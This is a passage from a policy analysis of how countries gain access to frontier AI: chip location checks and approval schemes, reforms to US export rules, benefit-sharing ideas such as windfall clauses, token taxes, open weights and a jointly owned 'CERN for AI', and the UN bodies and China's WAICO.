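A chip that replies quickly enough to a server in Kuala Lumpur can't be in mainland China. A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, so a late reply is a reason to investigate rather than proof of smuggling. To make a chip look closer, a smuggler would have to extract its secret key and put it in another device near the server. A round trip over the 8,000 kilometres between Europe and China would take about 80 milliseconds, which is much easier to measure than the few microseconds of extra delay that Belfield describes for a chip moved between them.

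In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location in this way. If the Chip Security Act makes such checks compulsory, BIS could approve honest Malaysian buyers individually. But Chinese companies could still rent a chip that had never left Kuala Lumpur, so BIS would also need to know who was using it.

Chips that need regular approval would do more to deter smuggling. In Belfield's account, a small processor on the chip would regularly require a new digital certificate from an outside party. Without it, the chip would slow down or stop, so smugglers would have little reason to steal it. But if the US government issued the certificates, India could no longer count on its installed chips to keep working for years if it had a dispute with Washington. Buying a chip would then carry much the same risk as relying on hosted access.

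Belfield also describes chips that start a large training run only if several parties approve it. If India and the United States each held a veto over the other's largest runs, both would give something up. This would be much more equal than remote shutdown, so Washington would be much less likely to agree to it.

Secure data centres abroad need no new invention, and the Diffusion Rule had already set out the guards, vetting and checks they would need. CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States continue to develop such centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither country overtook the United States in AI compute. Those safeguards have little to do with theft, because a Gulf state could guard every chip perfectly and still reach the limit on its compute.

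Identity checks on hosted models could help or harm foreign users. In June Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't check nationality. With reliable checks, a developer could block a few dangerous users and leave everyone else alone. But a government could also use the checks to cut off all foreigners while Americans kept access. American customers would then have less reason to demand an end to the ban.

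Anthropic already checks applicants through its verification programme, and OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. RUSI notes that some security researchers in these schemes don't know exactly what kind of access they have, which makes it hard to judge a model's abilities.

Defence-only tools, such as Anthropic's code-scanning product, avoid some of these problems by giving users only descriptions of flaws and repairs for them. Governments could go further by sharing repairs rather than tools. The White House's Gold Eagle programme collects software flaws, ranks them and coordinates repairs across American critical infrastructure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Gold Eagle*. An international version could send a Kenyan power company a repair without letting anyone in Kenya use the model that found the flaw. This would make Kenya safer but would not improve its own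 ability to find such flaws.

### Reforms that need no treaty

Washington could make its decisions fairer without negotiating with anyone. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for tiers of access but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those given less access. It wants governments and developers to publish what triggers a review and what makes a partner "trusted", and to leave detailed technical standards for later because they take longer to agree.

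RUSI would also apply some ordinary information security rules, under which people get only the access they need and only for as long as they need it. It asks whether the US government needs 30 days to test a new model or whether 30 was just the number it could negotiate.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of frontier models. The agency would have purpose-built emergency powers, safeguards against industry capture and, eventually, arrangements for recognising allies' reviews. Rasser says it is unclear whether any third party had validated the Amazon findings that prompted the June order.

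The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, so the June order could easily look like retaliation. Rasser's argument applies whether or not it was, because even an order with a sound technical basis should follow a proper process. If the government had good evidence, publishing its reasons would also have protected it from suspicion of retaliating.

The events of June might have gone differently under a process with notice, reasons and an appeal. The agency would have told Anthropic in writing what Amazon had found. If the danger was urgent, the agency could have ordered Fable 5 offline at once for two weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute could have repeated Amazon's test. The order would then have lapsed unless the agency showed at a hearing that the danger remained. The agency could have kept the technical details secret and published a summary. A hospital in Manchester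 would still have lost the model for a while, but it would have known when the order was due to expire.

Mutual recognition would help Britain most at first, since it already has experienced testers. Kenya would benefit only if a successful British or American test opened access to users everywhere.

For chips, the Carnegie Endowment recommended in May 2025 that Washington keep a tier system but treat India, Israel and Poland better and use chips to strike deals with "geopolitical swing states". This would correct some of the Diffusion Rule's odder rankings. But other countries still wouldn't know how to qualify, and deals would still favour those with something to trade. Brazil would benefit more from published criteria for moving between tiers.

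### Would a club with conditions make the hierarchy flatter?

All these schemes could make the hierarchy more orderly without making it more equal. Al Majalla argues that the "trusted partners" plan exposed a ranking within the West, in which one ally gets broad access, another gets limited access and a third may get none. Clear rules might even prolong such a ranking by making it harder for countries to object. Belfield accepts that critics could say the Secure Chips Agreement unfairly divides states into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it, as they have said of the nuclear treaty.

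Belfield replies that the export controls already exist and are likely to continue, so a country is better off with a way to get them lifted. This is convincing if the conditions are the only barrier to getting the chips. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, Brazil could in principle meet the standards and then train its own frontier models. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company in Brazil could have met every security condition and still have needed American permission to train them. The limit that CNAS recommended for the Gulf states would likewise let them increase their technical capability, but not to the highest level.

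The recent record gives countries little reason to trust such offers. India and Poland gained easier access to chips because Washington withdrew a rule, and Qatar negotiated its own deal. Singapore joined Pax Silica and later appeared on the list of countries that need licences. None of them clearly gained easier access by meeting published conditions, though Washington has offered few conditions that a country could meet.

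Clubs also have to compete with suppliers that impose fewer conditions. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks warned that other countries would ignore American rules if the United States slowed itself down, according to a CNBC story reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Sacks was worried about rules that slow American developers, but strict entry conditions could also lead countries to ignore American rules. A country is unlikely to accept years of inspections to get a model if it can download a nearly equal Chinese one. It might accept them for chips, which it can't easily buy elsewhere, so conditions on chips can be stricter than those on most models.

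BIS could test Belfield's reply fairly cheaply in Brazil. It could publish the conditions Brazil must meet to escape the November licence requirement, such as verifying the location of every advanced chip and prosecuting smugglers, and promise to lift the requirement within six months of Brazil meeting them. The United States could help pay for the inspectors. If Brazil met the conditions and BIS kept its promise, Malaysia and Thailand would have good reason to accept the same ones.

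## Could AI capability be shared or jointly owned?

Conditional clubs change who may buy advanced AI, but the leading countries and companies still own it. More ambitious proposals would give other countries some of the income from AI, some of the means to build it, or part ownership of it. Supporters call this benefit sharing.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) identifies three motives for sharing AI's benefits. Sharing could speed up growth in poorer countries, help them run and regulate technology for themselves, or serve the foreign policy of the country that shares. The last two motives can conflict. If the United States offered Kenya cheap models in return for diplomatic support, Kenya might come to rely on them so heavily that it couldn't refuse later US requests.

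The table starts with the proposals that transfer the least power.

| Proposal | Power to build AI | Power to use AI | Power to decide who uses it | Added security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI profits | Only if the money buys chips and staff | Some, if recipients spend it on AI | None | Very little |
| Tax on AI usage | Same as above | Slightly less if prices rise | None | Very little |
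| Subsidised services and training | Some, through trained staff | More, until the supplier stops | None | Misuse, which the supplier can watch for |
| Regional computing centres | Some | More | Some, for whoever runs the centre | Smuggling of chips and secret training |
| Published weights | Some, by adapting models | Much more | Nobody can cut off existing users | Misuse that nobody can reverse |
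| Jointly owned frontier project | A great deal | A great deal | A vote for each member | Another target for theft and more pressure to race |

### A share of the profits

*The Windfall Clause* (2019), an earlier paper by O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise part of their profits to the common good if those profits become extraordinarily large. A company might agree to this early on because it would probably never have to pay.

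For the same reason, poorer countries might never receive anything. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the threshold could be a tangible fraction of the world's economic output. That output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so at a threshold of 1 per cent, a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever made.

The promise would also have to survive pressure from shareholders. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and planned to pass anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

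Governments could instead tax AI companies and spend the money on foreign aid, but they have a poor record of keeping aid promises. Only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the United Nations aid target in 2023. Dennis and colleagues also describe an international fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. The fund could pay out much sooner than a windfall clause. It would also act as a kind of insurance, because the shares would probably rise in value as AI disrupted more jobs.

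### Taxing AI where people use it

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a tax that would go to the customer's government, wherever the developer or its servers were. For a Kenyan who spends $20 on an American model, a 10 per cent tax would work like this:

1. The American developer owes Kenya $2.
2. The cloud company that runs the model counts the tokens and checks the developer's figures.
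3. If the cloud company can't verify the count, it applies a standard charge based on average use of that type of model.
4. If that fails too, independent auditors examine how the model produced its answers.

Researchers haven't yet made the second and third steps reliable, so for now auditors would need inside access to the models, and developers would resist giving it.

Kenya may not need most of this machinery. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, the tax authority mainly needs to know what the customer paid, and many countries already tax foreign digital services that way. Irwin and colleagues argue that tokens are a steadier basis for a tax than computing operations, because a more efficient model produces the same answer with fewer operations. But if greater efficiency halves the price, it also halves the amount a percentage tax collects, and only a fixed charge per token would avoid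 that.

The revenue would be modest in countries that use little AI. If a million Kenyans each paid $20 a month, the tax would raise:

1,000,000 × $20 × 12 × 10% = $24 million a year

That is about 40 cents for each person in Kenya. The United States would collect far more, because Americans spend more on AI. The tax would therefore do more to help each country raise money from its own users than to move money from rich countries to poor ones.

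The proposal exempts AI that businesses buy for their own operations, to avoid discouraging investment. But a Nairobi bank that replaced its clerks with AI agents would pay nothing, even though Kenya would lose the clerks' income tax, a kind of loss the proposal was partly meant to make up for. A business running a downloaded model on its own machines wouldn't receive a bill. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips to help find such users.

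The United States might also retaliate. It threatened tariffs when European countries taxed American digital companies. Irwin and colleagues recommend that countries introduce the tax in groups. The EU could probably withstand American pressure better than Kenya could on its own.

### Cheaper services, computing credits and training

At the start of 2025, individuals paid the same price for leading AI subscriptions everywhere, according to Dennis and colleagues. At $20 a month, a year's subscription costs at least a fifth of the average annual income in the poorest countries. OpenAI introduced a much cheaper plan in India that August, which suggests that companies will sometimes cut prices to win customers without any benefit-sharing agreement. Free Chinese models also weaken the case for subsidising everyday uses such as translation.

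Governments and charities could still pay for things that companies have less reason to offer, such as cloud computing credits. A credit lets a Kenyan start-up train a small model without buying chips. The donor can increase the credit if the project goes well, but can also withdraw it. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country may be worse off after losing promised help than if it had never planned around it.

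The benefits of training people last longer, but many of those trained leave the country. In 2022, only about one in five AI researchers trained in India had reportedly stayed there. To keep its engineers, a country needs jobs for them, and computing power and data for them to work with.

Electricity and internet access matter even more. Only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and cheaper AI cannot help the rest until they are connected. For many countries, power lines and mobile phone masts might be the most valuable help an AI fund could pay for, and they add almost no risk of misuse.

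### Should developers publish their best models?

Open release would give excluded countries much more independence than subsidised services, but it would also make dangerous abilities available to everyone. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect highly capable open models to drastically increase the danger from malicious users, for instance by helping them make biological weapons. They doubt that better defences would solve the problem, because some weapons are much easier to use than to defend against. Both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prepare for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development.

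The usual reply is that countries can share income and services without sharing weights. This addresses the danger of misuse well, because developers can limit how customers modify a hosted model and close the accounts of people who abuse it. But developers' control over access also let Washington cut off a British hospital in June.

Developers could compromise by publishing older models. At the present rate of progress, a year-old model would be about 14 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index, but it would still be good enough for many schools and clinics. The delay would give defenders time to fix the software flaws that the model could find. It would do much less to prevent biological attacks, because knowledge of how to make a pathogen would still be dangerous a year later.

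The danger a release adds also depends on what people can already download. If a Chinese model with the same abilities is available, publishing an American one gives attackers little new. A government could therefore ask developers to test each older model against the best public ones and publish it only if it isn't noticeably more dangerous. Kenya would get a model it could keep and adapt, but would have no say over whether developers built or published another.

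### Regional computing centres

Some countries are trying to share chips rather than models. India's public AI programme aims to provide more than 38,000 AI processors for Indian developers. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) describes a February conference session at which the Indian official Saurabh Garg outlined Maitri, a platform that would share access to AI resources. If India opened its chips to Kenyan developers, they would have an alternative to American and Chinese cloud companies. India would still decide who could use the chips, and Washington would still influence how many more India could buy.

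The Global Center on AI Governance has asked the UN for a dedicated fund to build computing capacity in the Global South, with particular attention to fragile states. Donors would have to keep paying into it, because AI chips fall far behind the frontier within about five years. They would also need a fair way to decide where to build. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), which compared nine global funds, associates success with independent review bodies insulated from politics.

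A shared centre adds some security risk, since smugglers could steal the chips or a customer could secretly train a dangerous model. Dennis and colleagues suggest that operators classify the work their customers run, to catch large training jobs. A centre that serves many small users would also be unlikely to train a frontier model by accident, because those users' work would occupy its chips.

### What would a "CERN for AI" cost?

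CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states jointly pay for particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. People who want a "CERN for AI" mean several things by it. Dennis and colleagues use the comparison for a shared pool of computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals that range from a joint safety laboratory to a "Multinational AGI Consortium". A safety laboratory would help its members judge how dangerous a model was, but only a consortium that trained frontier models would give its members their own supply of those models.

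Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies to carry out frontier training at very secure sites. Belfield thinks this would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than leaving the work to companies or one country. For France or Japan, much would depend on the voting rules. If the United States could still cut off the other members, they would have paid for the project without gaining control over their own access to it.

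Middle powers could build their own instead. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 might need a 5-gigawatt data centre and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Taking $250 billion as the total gives:

$250 billion ÷ 5 gigawatts = $50 billion per gigawatt

Suppose that Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea built a 1-gigawatt centre, which would be a large site by today's standards. Together their economies produce about $20 trillion a year, so the cost would be:

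$50 billion ÷ $20 trillion = 0.25 per cent of one year's output

Spread over five years, this is $10 billion a year, roughly seven times CERN's annual budget but an eighth of the $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025. Hiring would cost less than the hardware. Top researchers can earn more than $1 million a year, so even a thousand of them might cost little more than $1 billion a year, though politicians might find those salaries hard to defend.

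Keeping up would be much harder. The world's AI compute is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so if the six countries took two years to build their centre, its share of that compute would be about a tenth of what it would be today. To stay near the frontier, they would have to keep expanding it. The full 5-gigawatt version would cost 1.25 per cent of a year's output, which they could afford only by treating AI as a major defence programme.

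The project would still need Nvidia's chips, so Washington could block it. These six countries would have some leverage in return, because Japanese companies supply chip factories and South Korean ones make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Adding the Netherlands, where ASML is based, would strengthen their position.

Another frontier developer would add risk, because more competition could lead everyone to cut back on safety testing. Giving each government a copy of the weights would also create at least six places to steal them from. The members could avoid this by keeping the model at one secure site. Each member would be guaranteed access, a right France lacked in June, and could be cut off only after a vote of all members.

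Kenya would gain little from a jointly owned AI project unless it could join or buy access cheaply. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that could develop or buy AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. Kenya might do better with such a body, because adapting an existing model to find crop diseases or read X-rays costs far less than competing to train the best one.

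### The UN has a forum but no fund

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for two new AI bodies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, academics and civil society. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives them assessments of the evidence.

The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a week after Washington lifted its ban on foreign use of Fable 5. The panel's 40 experts presented a report they had completed in three months. In it they warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Participants called for narrower digital divides and more technical cooperation. They will meet again in New York in May 2027, Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported.

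Kenya can object in these bodies, but it can't use them to make anyone sell or share anything. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) notes that they can't produce binding rules and that no one at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The panel could still be useful to governments that can't afford their own testers, because its assessments don't come from the US government, the Chinese government or a company with a commercial interest. Publishing them adds very little security risk.

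The UN has made less progress on funding. According to Caixin Global (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said in July that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for training and other capacity building. He also said the UN would soon propose a global AI development fund. A proposal would not guarantee funding, and the largest AI companies are in the United States, whose government would rather sell AI than give it away.

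### China's new organisation

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members by early August: 16 from Asia (including Russia), 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe. The founders included Kenya, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia. The last three were among the five countries that Washington's chip rule singled out four months later, but there is no public evidence that their membership influenced BIS's choice.

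Any country can apply to join WAICO, and the agreement sets no conditions on how members guard their chips or models. WAICO is supposed to train people, coordinate standards, support open-source development, and match members that need AI with members that can supply it. It covers only civilian AI. None of the functions that Magliveras lists would oblige China to hand over a model or a chip.

On paper, members have much more say over the organisation's decisions than countries have over American export controls. The council tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority of those voting, with at least two-thirds of members present. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 could pass a decision. China couldn't pass a decision alone, but it hosts the headquarters and would supply much of the technology, so other members might hesitate to vote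 against it.

Members' annual contributions will follow a scale modelled on the Universal Postal Union's, which has a special class for the least developed countries. WAICO can also accept donations from companies and charge for services. An analyst at the European think tank CEIAS noted that little was known about its funding or specific projects.

The clearest pledges have come from China. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). There are more than 130 developing countries, so each would get seven or eight places a year on average. Caixin Global reported that China also plans to provide 30 countries with an AI weather warning system. The system could save lives and would hardly help an attacker.

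Helping members build large models would be harder, because China is short of advanced chips for its own developers. China could instead offer members its best model weights, but in the month of the signing, Chinese officials were discussing whether to withhold those weights from foreigners. Sharing them through WAICO would also carry the same risk of misuse as publishing them, since the organisation sets no security conditions for members.

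China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reported four days later that China was the first of 38 founding members to do so. The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Magliveras warns that if only three did, two of them could run the organisation.
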